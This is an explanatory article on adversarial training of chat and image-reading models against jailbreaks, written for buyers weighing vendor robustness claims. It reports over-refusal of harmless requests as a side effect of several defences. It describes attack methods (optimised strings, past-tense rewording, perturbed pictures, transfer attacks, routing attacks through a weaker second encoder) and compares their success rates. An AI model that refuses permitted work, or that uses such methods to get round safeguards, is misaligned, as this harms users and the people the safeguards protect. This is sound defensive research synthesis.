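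One serious objection to this view is that preventing jailbreaks may be the simpler task. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, whereas a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. This makes it hard to define what the model should never reveal, and harder to test whether it does.

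Schwinn and colleagues raise another objection to their own position, and it seems stronger. Filters can recognise harmful requests and replies by their meaning, while an adversarial image differs from an innocent one only by faint noise. Filters for requests and replies have done well in experiments, whereas early attempts to detect small pixel changes largely failed. The modest robustness scores of the best image classifiers are therefore no reason to expect chat products to do equally badly.

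Newer models are also harder to jailbreak than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but they distinguish the average case from the worst case. A model can resist nearly all the prompts that ordinary users try and still fail against a determined expert. Which case matters more depends on the customer. A shop's help desk mostly needs protection from casual mischief, while a model that could help someone make a weapon must resist determined experts.

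Both papers rely on case studies, and their forecast of slow progress may turn out to be wrong. Even if it is, the vendor's inference from image robustness to jailbreak resistance still fails, because the two problems are defined differently.

### What does carry over

The best argument for the vendor is that the min-max objective is general. Nothing in it requires pictures. Xhonneux and colleagues start from the same formula as Mądry's team and change the set of allowed perturbations, so that the attacker shifts the embeddings of a prompt instead of the colours of a picture. They also change the loss:

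```
min over θ of  E [ − log p( safe reply | x + δ )  +  log p( harmful reply | x + δ ) ]
```

Here x is the embedded prompt, and p is the probability the model assigns to a reply. The attack searches for the δ that makes one particular harmful reply as likely as possible. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under that attack. An attack on a classifier, by contrast, normally succeeds if it produces any wrong label.

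So "we used PGD adversarial training" can be a meaningful statement about a language model, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that this kind of training also helped against several attacks in ordinary text. But only the method carries over from images, not the scores. Even the radius is measured differently. Xhonneux and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.1, which look similar to the 8/255 (about 0.031) used for images but are relative to the average size of a token's embedding rather than to a range of brightness. Hu and colleagues set no radius and limited the attack only by its number of steps. A vendor that trained its assistant this way should report how the assistant then did against jailbreaks.

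Stating the threat model in advance, using adaptive attacks and counting the worst case make sense for a chat product too. Schwinn and colleagues say the old warnings against relying on secrecy still apply, but they find that the old best practices are generally not enough for language models, because adapting an attack takes much more human work. They also expect fewer outsiders to retest published defences, since large models are expensive to run. A vendor with good testing habits therefore has to spend more on its own tests, and a buyer should ask for the results of those tests on the assistant.

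The score can also be weak evidence that a vendor took care with its assistant. A company that ran the full AutoAttack suite correctly on its own image classifier, and can explain gradient masking, probably employs people who understand attacks, but those people may never have worked on the assistant. If the vendor just downloaded a leading model from RobustBench and quoted its published score, the score reflects someone else's competence. Specialists who know what AutoAttack measures should also know that it doesn't test jailbreaks, so a vendor that offers the score as proof of jailbreak resistance gives the buyer a reason to doubt either its expertise or its honesty.

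## What adversarial training has done for language models

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether PGD adversarial training makes language models resist jailbreaks. Adversarially trained models withstand several kinds of attack far better than the models they started from. But they also tend to refuse more harmless requests, and most still fail when a harmful request differs enough from those in training.

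### R2D2 and training on attacked text

Jain and colleagues made the earliest attempts in 2023, when they tried simple forms of adversarial training on chat models and reported negative results. In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) in *HarmBench*, a paper better known for its set of harmful test requests. Xhonneux and colleagues credit R2D2 as the first method to work against a variety of attacks.

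R2D2 trains a model on attacked requests. The attack searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes a particular harmful reply more likely. A full search takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attacked requests and slightly improved the attack on eight of them at each training step. They then adjusted the model's weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, and also trained it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Even so, 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s.

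After R2D2 training, optimised strings succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differed from the one used in training, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may have to train against several kinds of attack at once.

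### Continuous adversarial training, step by step

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the slow search through text with PGD-style steps on embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works like this:

1. Take a harmful request from the training set, together with a harmful reply to avoid and a refusal to give instead.
2. Compute how a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability of the harmful reply.
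3. Move the embeddings a small step in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely, staying within the radius. Repeat this ten times.
4. Keep the perturbation in place and adjust the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
5. Train on ordinary requests and good answers as well, without any perturbation.

Steps 1 to 4 follow the min-max objective for embeddings given earlier. Step 5 adds a term for ordinary requests:

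```
E_ordinary [ − log p( good answer | x ) ]
```

This term keeps the model useful, because a model can satisfy the rest of the objective by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. They also limited how far training could push the safety terms (those for the refusal and the harmful reply), because models pushed too far stopped answering ordinary requests.

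Perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so the experiment tests whether a model that withstands them also withstands inputs that people can type.

A variant called CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

```
h = log [ p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x) ]  −  log [ p(harmful reply | x + δ) / p₀(harmful reply | x) ]

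loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²
```

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, and h measures how much training has strengthened the preference for refusing. The loss is lowest when h reaches a fixed target, so training doesn't push the model past it. Xhonneux and colleagues set β to 0.25, which makes the target 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's should then grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

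### What happened to five models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model and training | Optimised string | Evolved prompt | Rewriting by another model | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
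| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
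| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

(The original table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of settings show that it was CAT. Its 99% must also be a slip, since one request in 40 is worth 2.5 points.)

Training on embeddings also made the models more resistant to text attacks. Optimised strings became much less effective against every model, although the training had not included them. The benefit was less reliable when another model rewrote the request. CAT made no difference to how well that attack worked on Phi-3-Mini and little difference on Mistral.

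Two control experiments support the conclusion that the perturbations caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, optimised strings succeeded on only one request fewer than before. Training with a single attack step per example lowered the success rate by 62.5 percentage points. The team also attacked the embeddings with no limit on the radius, which broke every model. This test is the equivalent of the large-radius check for image classifiers, and its result makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation.

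Vendors could easily overstate these results. The paper reports 100% robustness for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO. This holds for the three attacks above, but a fourth, which places examples in the prompt, succeeded on 17.5% of requests. Zero successes in 40 tries is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to optimised strings, but judging by the p-value, this is based on only about four data points.

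### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as they process embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected the inner layers to represent more abstract features than the input does, so that training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They used PGD to find perturbations at four layers that pushed the model towards a harmful reply, then trained it to refuse despite them.

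They combined this with embedding perturbations on Llama 3 8B and compared the result with ordinary refusal training:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The Llama 3 comparison added both kinds of perturbation at once, so it doesn't show how much the latent ones contributed. The attack success rates may also be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the "successes" their automated judge counted were false positives. But they still found ways to jailbreak the trained Llama 3 model by hand.

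### Adding reworded requests

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) targets the weakness that R2D2 and CAT both showed against reworded requests. It first rewords a harmful request using a set of persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. The training therefore covers small regions around many phrasings of a request as well as around the original.

They also counted a request as lost if any one of seven tests succeeded, as AutoAttack does for a picture. The table shows their results for Zephyr 7B on 40 requests. It also shows how many of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, each model answered.

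| Training | Strongest single attack | Any attack | XSTest answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% | $20 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some optimised strings | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

MixAT beat CAT on every measure here and cost less. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 90% to 25%, but the share of XSTest requests the model answered fell from 98% to 40%. For the largest model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 7.5%, and the model answered 47.2% of XSTest requests.

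Latent adversarial training was harder to assess. Dékány and colleagues found that at least one attack succeeded on 40% of prompts against the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri's team had released, but on 67.5% against a version they trained themselves with the public code. If a vendor says it "used latent adversarial training", its model could therefore have either result or a different one.

Even the ranking of two released models can change between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues tested R2D2 and CAT on Zephyr with an attack in which another model rewrites the requests. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against R2D2 (their text gives 40%) and 10% of the time against CAT. Dékány and colleagues used the same type of attack and found the reverse, with success rates of 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both tests used 40 requests, and differences in the attack's settings may account for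 much of the disagreement, so neither result is a safe basis for choosing between the methods.

### How much cheaper the newer methods are

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their approach needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They counted about 166 million passes through the model for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The figure of 299 is for CAPO, and by the same count CAT needs about 708 times less computation than R2D2. But they assumed 2,000 training steps for R2D2 with 32 attacked requests in each, whereas the HarmBench paper describes 500 steps with eight.

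The savings in time and money are smaller. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The *MixAT* estimates put CAT at about a tenth of R2D2's cost. But any company that trains a 7-billion-parameter model can afford $20, so expense isn't a plausible reason for a vendor not to try the method on a model of that size.

### Refusing harmless requests

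R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' test, which included "Tell me a story". They had written these requests as commands, like the harmful ones in HarmBench, and R2D2 had partly learned to refuse that style. It would answer the same request in a different style, and they found examples of this with harmful requests too. On a larger set of restyled harmful requests, though, R2D2 answered only 12.5%, so the effect was weaker there than these examples suggest.

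Earlier tests had missed the problem because they did not all use the same format. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template, a set of markers that shows who is speaking. Researchers often leave the template out when they test general knowledge and include it when they test safety. A model can then do well on both tests without being both knowledgeable and safe in the format customers use. Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 exam questions using the template. The original Zephyr refused none, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version refused 217.

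CAT did well on the paper's 40 harmless requests, but the CAT version of Zephyr answered only about half of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the original answered nearly all of them.

The quality of answers can suffer as well. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and had a judge model compare their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The share of comparisons that the trained model won, adjusted for length, fell for all six:

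| Model | Original | After CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Multiple-choice exams barely detect this kind of damage. Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT version of Mistral lost fewer than four points on a general-knowledge exam. A vendor that cites only exam scores has therefore not shown that its assistant still answers ordinary questions well after safety training.

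### Requests unlike the training set

Hu and colleagues argue that a stronger search near each training example can't make up for ways of asking that the examples leave out. The clearest evidence against R2D2 comes from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), in which rephrasing requests in the past tense, with 20 attempts at each, raised the attack success rate against R2D2 from 23% to 98%. Hu and colleagues also mention translation as a weakness, but the study they cite for it attacked GPT-4, not one of the adversarially trained models discussed here.

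Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a reply to requests that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then applied CAT, without a radius, to the resulting 1,600 requests.

The team tested the result on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, except for the last column:

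| Training | Optimised string | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Generated natural requests | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
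| Generated requests, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers are a related defence that retrains the model's internal representations of harmful content. Their XSTest score isn't comparable with the others because their training used XSTest. The "any attack" column also includes plain requests that the team sent 1,000 times each.

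CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT stopped nearly all the random variations and optimised strings, but generated natural requests still succeeded at least 77% of the time. A model trained only on the generated requests, without perturbation, resisted other generated requests fairly well but failed against 88% of the random variations. DAT needed both the generated requests and the perturbation to resist both kinds of attack, which supports the argument that a weak search and narrow training examples are separate problems. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT lowered the success rate for any attack to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

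But the comparison favours DAT, because the attack that decides the "any attack" column generates requests in the same way that DAT generates its training data. MixAT did at least as well as DAT against every other attack in the table except random variations, where it was two points worse. So the results show that the older methods left a large gap and DAT closed much of it for one kind of natural request. DAT has not yet been tested against translations or requests that people write themselves.

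Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound:

```
| risk over natural requests − risk over generated requests |  ≤  2 · M · ε
```

M is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the generated requests for a given harmful reply differ, on average, from natural ones. If the generator imitates people perfectly, ε is zero and the two risks are equal. The bound gives a reason to want a good generator, but a buyer can't calculate its value because nobody can measure ε over everything people might write. The bound also applies to unfiltered output, whereas the team trained on the 16 most effective requests out of each 1,000. This filtering seems to have been important in practice. Models trained on the best 16 withstood 78% of generated natural requests, compared with 39% for models trained on the worst 16.

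DAT also increases refusals. On Qwen2.5 14B, it cut the share of XSTest requests answered from 74.8% to 46.4%. These percentages are comparable only within one paper, since the unmodified Llama 3 8B scores 66% in the DAT paper and 98% in *MixAT*.

### Why embedding perturbations help at all

Until 2026, nobody had a theory of why training on inputs that no one can type should protect a model against text. Fu and Wang proved a result for a much simpler system, a linear transformer that reads a list of worked examples and predicts a number for a new case. During training, an attacker perturbs the embeddings of the examples. At test time, an attacker changes the last few examples themselves, which stands in for adding a string to a harmful request. The error under attack has an upper bound of the form:

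```
risk  ≤  C₁ · ( 1 + k·ρ²/N² ) · ( σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴ ) / ( σ_min⁴ + ε⁴ )  +  C₂
```

In this bound, ε is the training radius, ρ is the attack radius at test time, k is the number of examples attacked out of N, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks an input in different directions. Changing an input also moves its embedding, so the two kinds of attack are related. A larger training radius increases the denominator and lowers the bound.

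Fu and Wang offer this as the mechanism behind CAT in real models, but the step from their system to those models is an analogy. Their system predicts numbers, and nothing in it corresponds to a harmful reply. The bound also covers only attacks within a radius, so it helps explain protection near the training examples but does not predict protection against a new way of asking.

The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values both do harm, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven ones. On Llama 2, the success rate of optimised strings fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6%, with little loss of answer quality. But on Llama 3.1, the model won only 29.7% of comparisons of answer quality, down from 45.7% with CAT. The new version also gave the safety terms a fifth of the weight they had in CAT, which could explain some of the gains in answer quality on other models. Varying the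 strength of the penalty made little difference, so the experiments only weakly support the theory.

### Concentrating on the hardest examples

All these methods average the loss over training examples, so a few requests that still break the model can disappear among many that don't. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which gives the harder examples more weight. Each example's weight is proportional to:

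```
exp( loss / τ )
```

Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. With τ at 10, they get about 45% and 55% of the weight, which is close to a plain average. With τ at 1, the harder one gets 88%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training. A developer can add WARDEN to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing how those methods generate attacks.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the most room for improvement. Adding it to CAPO on Mistral 7B cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little change in usefulness. On Zephyr 7B, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but so did the share of harmless requests answered, from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version of CAT with WARDEN on Llama 3 8B stopped every attack in the test but refused 35% of harmless requests.

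WARDEN can only give more weight to examples the developer already has, so Zhang, Birrell and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that differ substantially from those in training.

### What "adversarially trained" means for a buyer

Training on perturbed embeddings reduced the success of attacks in ordinary text, including some not used in training, but the same models failed on most of the generated natural requests. These results would be consistent if protection extends to attacks close to the training examples and weakens as requests move away from them. Such training is more useful to a buyer whose users will mostly copy known jailbreaks than to one who expects an inventive attacker.

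The phrase "adversarially trained" also covers very different amounts of work. Some developers collect jailbreaks beforehand and train on that fixed set. Xhonneux and colleagues treat this as a separate approach because the attacks don't adapt to the model. Dékány and colleagues tested the difference by generating all of MixAT's attacks on the original model before training began. On Llama 3 8B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the Llama 2 report as an example of adversarial training, but optimised strings succeeded on 42.5% of requests to Llama 2's 7B chat model before Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT.

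A buyer can take "adversarially trained" as a sign that the developer worked on the problem, and can expect fewer successes from attacks like those in training. The phrase doesn't imply any particular success rate, and the model may still fail on a simple rewording. The developer should say which attacks it trained against, whether it regenerated them as the model changed, and how many harmless requests the finished model refuses in its normal chat format.

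Buyers of products built on frontier models need to be even more careful, because the models in these training experiments all have downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. The results don't show whether the developer of a closed frontier model uses any of these methods, or how well they would work at that scale. A vendor that says its supplier's model is adversarially trained should be able to point to the supplier's own statement and to jailbreak tests of the version it sells.

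## Models that take images: where the score bears on jailbreaks

Many assistants now accept pictures as well as text. A picture is a list of colour values that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, so image input allows the kind of attack that researchers designed PGD and AutoAttack for. If the invented vendor's 71% describes the part of its assistant that reads pictures, it may have some bearing on jailbreaks.

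### How a language model reads a picture

Most of the research uses LLaVA 1.5, an open multimodal model with three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small network converts these lists into the same form as token embeddings. The language model processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's text and writes a reply. The encoder is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and a text that describes it get similar numbers.

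An attacker who has the model's weights can search for a harmful picture with PGD:

```
max over δ of  log p( harmful reply | picture + δ, text )     where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

The gradient runs from the reply back through the language model and the image encoder to the picture's colour values. At LLaVA 1.5's usual picture size of 336 by 336 pixels, the attacker can adjust 338,688 of these values. The attacker can then upload the perturbed picture, whereas a perturbed token embedding usually matches no text that anyone could type.

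A vendor can run AutoAttack on the encoder alone by using it as a classifier. CLIP, for example, can classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the closest match. The complete assistant writes open-ended text, so researchers attack it with versions of Auto-PGD that use a loss computed from the reply.

### Robust CLIP: a new encoder in an old model

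Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained only the encoder. Their method, FARE, uses the min-max objective with a different loss:

```
min over φ of  E [ max over δ of  ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖² ]     where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. Training makes the new encoder's output for an attacked picture match the original's output for the unaltered picture. The language model therefore receives roughly the numbers it was trained to use and needs no retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues trained versions at l-infinity radii of 2/255 and 4/255, with ten PGD steps and about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. They put the encoders into LLaVA 1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B, another open model.

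In one test, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as false financial advice or a link to a malicious site. They used six sentences and 25 pictures for each. The attack succeeded every time at 2/255 when LLaVA used ordinary CLIP, but never at 4/255 when it used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. They found that the attack was much less successful with 500, so a vendor's short test could make an undefended model look safer than it is.

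The encoder's own score poorly predicted how the complete model behaved. TeCoA, an older adversarial training method for CLIP, reached 44.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under two Auto-PGD attacks, while FARE reached 33.3%. But LLaVA described attacked images better with the FARE encoder, and the two encoders did about equally well against jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks at much larger radii

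A small radius is a realistic limit for an attack on an honest user. A third party publishes an altered picture, the user gives it to the assistant without noticing the changes, and the assistant passes on the attacker's message. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker. They choose the picture and have no reason to keep the changes invisible, so they don't have to stay within a limit of 4/255.

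Schlarmann and colleagues therefore ran their jailbreak test at radii of 16/255 and above. They optimised a picture against each version of LLaVA, then sent it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests succeeded:

| Encoder (training radius) | Unaltered picture | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
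| FARE (4/255) | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The adversarially trained encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect at 16/255, four times their training radius, and part of it at 64/255. But about a third of the requests succeeded even with an unaltered image, and adversarial training didn't change that. A vendor could describe the FARE result at 16/255 as a drop from 24 successes to 15, or as compliance with 15 of 40 harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind were still improving.

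### Training the encoder on far more pictures

Staying close to the original CLIP limits how robust FARE can become. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, instead took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on web-scale data at 4/255, then trained LLaVA's connecting network and language model to work with them. On a captioning test that scores descriptions by their similarity to human-written ones, an attack at 4/255 cut the score from 126.5 to 3.6 with ordinary CLIP, from 117.3 to 35.1 with FARE, and from 110.4 to 76.6 with the larger Robust-LLaVA encoder.

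In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained their own encoder from scratch, at 4/255 and finally at 8/255, then continued adversarial training on the complete LLaVA model. They repeated the chosen-sentence attack at 16/255, with 60 attempts per model. It succeeded every time against ordinary CLIP, 65% of the time against FARE and 3.3% of the time against their model trained at 8/255. FARE had stopped every attempt at 4/255, so a perfect result at one radius is a poor predictor of the result at another. The test measured whether an attacker could make the model produce prewritten insults, false claims and malicious links, not whether the model would help with a harmful request.

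Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several encoders in LLaVA 1.5 7B. Their best-balanced model combined an encoder trained on web-scale pictures and captions with further adversarial training of the language model, both at 4/255. The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with the strongest attack at 8/255:

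| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Answers, unaltered | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| Web-scale encoder | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |
| Web-scale encoder, further training | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44% | 30.19% |

The further training helped only because the encoder was already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the captioning score fell to 54.83 on unaltered pictures and to zero under attack. Wang and colleagues tried the same thing and also got an unusable model. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it adversarially trained its multimodal model even if the training made the model worse on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

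### Toxic replies, and a problem with the counts

Both papers from Malik's team also report a jailbreak test. They optimised a picture to encourage abusive language and sent it with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. An automated classifier then counted the toxic replies. These are the 2026 counts:

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
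| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP, a method similar to FARE | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Web-scale encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Web-scale encoder, further training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Every adversarially trained encoder cut the number of toxic replies by more than half at a radius of 16/255, but FARE did worse than no defence at 128/255. The larger radius is half the brightness range, so the attacker can replace most of what the original picture showed.

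The results at larger radii may be unreliable. The 2025 paper's counts for ordinary CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP at 128/255 match the 2026 paper's counts at 64/255, so at least one paper must have the radius wrong. Both papers also include the row with 272 toxic replies, but they list it under different encoders. The best result in *Robust-LLaVA*, 137 toxic replies against 503 for ordinary CLIP, comes from the affected table.

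The attack may also have been too weak. Every change allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so a thorough search should do at least as well at the larger radius, yet the count for ordinary CLIP fell from 573 to 503. The 2026 table has no row for unaltered pictures, so it doesn't show how many of the 196 replies in the best result were due to the attack. The test also measures abusive language, which is a different harm from useful instructions for a crime.

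### What robust encoders cost

The loss in ordinary performance depended on the encoder. FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 37.1% to 27.6% in Schlarmann's test, and the larger Robust-LLaVA encoder lowered it from 44.1% to 24.3% in Malik's. Wang and colleagues' encoder scored 45.1% on such questions, against 46.1% for ordinary CLIP at the same picture size. Their version with the strongest further training scored 38.9%. A customer who wants an assistant to read receipts or forms should ask specifically for its accuracy on these questions.

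Poor picture quality can badly hurt these models' performance. When Malik and colleagues reduced the contrast of pictures in five stages, the captioning score fell by 31% between the mildest and most severe stages with ordinary CLIP, and by 94% to 96% with the adversarially trained encoders. These encoders coped better with JPEG compression. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit using naturally difficult pictures, found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

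Adding random noise to each picture before the encoder reads it takes far less computation than retraining. In the 2026 experiments, this raised an undefended LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker accounted for the noise. Malik and colleagues say that the benefit doesn't extend to a fully informed attacker who adapts to the defence, so a vendor that relies on noise should be asked for an adaptive test.

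### What a robust encoder leaves open

A harmful request in text never passes through the vision encoder, so a new encoder does little to stop someone who can jailbreak the assistant by rewording a request. The 12 to 14 successes with unaltered pictures in Schlarmann's test show this.

Adversarial training also gives little protection against words and scenes that a person could recognise in the picture, because a good encoder is supposed to pass them on. *Robust-LLaVA* includes a test of 600 harmful instructions whose harmful content appears legibly in the picture. The attack succeeded 62.4% of the time with ordinary CLIP, 55.9% with FARE, and 48.1% and 45.4% with the two larger encoders. The improvement is modest, and some of it may have come from the larger encoders' difficulty in reading text.

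Adversarial training may push attackers towards pictures that contain readable text. When Wang and colleagues attacked their own models at 16/255, parts of the target sentence began to appear as visible writing in the perturbed pictures. A filter that reads text in uploaded pictures would be a sensible addition, but it would need to be tested separately.

Adding a second encoder can undo the protection a robust encoder provides. Some multimodal models use two encoders to capture more detail, and Malik and colleagues tried adding ordinary CLIP beside their robust one. The captioning score on unaltered pictures rose from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under a single Auto-PGD attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker could attack the model through the weaker encoder. A vendor could truthfully report the robust encoder's score for this product, but that score would be almost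 worthless as evidence of the product's robustness.

These experiments used small open models, most of which paired a language model of about 7 billion parameters with CLIP or a similar model as the image encoder. Current commercial assistants may refuse harmful requests far more often to begin with, and may process images differently.

### Whether an attacker needs the vendor's model

The attacks above used the target model's weights, which in 2024 looked like a serious obstacle to jailbreaking closed products with pictures. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found that pictures optimised to jailbreak one model hardly ever worked on another unless the two were very similar. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attributed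 this to differences in how models represent pictures internally, and made image jailbreaks transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since reported strong transfer from a single open model to others, so a vendor can no longer rely on private weights to prevent these attacks.

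Attacks that only spoil the description of a picture had already transferred from one model to another. Schlarmann and colleagues found that pictures made to attack OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5, although the two models share only the CLIP encoder. With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same pictures. A vendor that uses a public encoder should therefore assume that attackers can use it to develop their attacks.

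### A claim that could be sound

The vendor could make a defensible claim about jailbreaks delivered through images if it tested the whole assistant. With invented numbers, the claim might read: "We adversarially trained the only image encoder in version 4 of our assistant at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. With unaltered pictures, the assistant complied with 2% of 1,000 harmful requests for help with fraud or violence. When testers with full access optimised changes to the pictures against the complete assistant, within the same radius, it complied with 3%. With the ordinary encoder, it complied with 41% under the same kind of attack."

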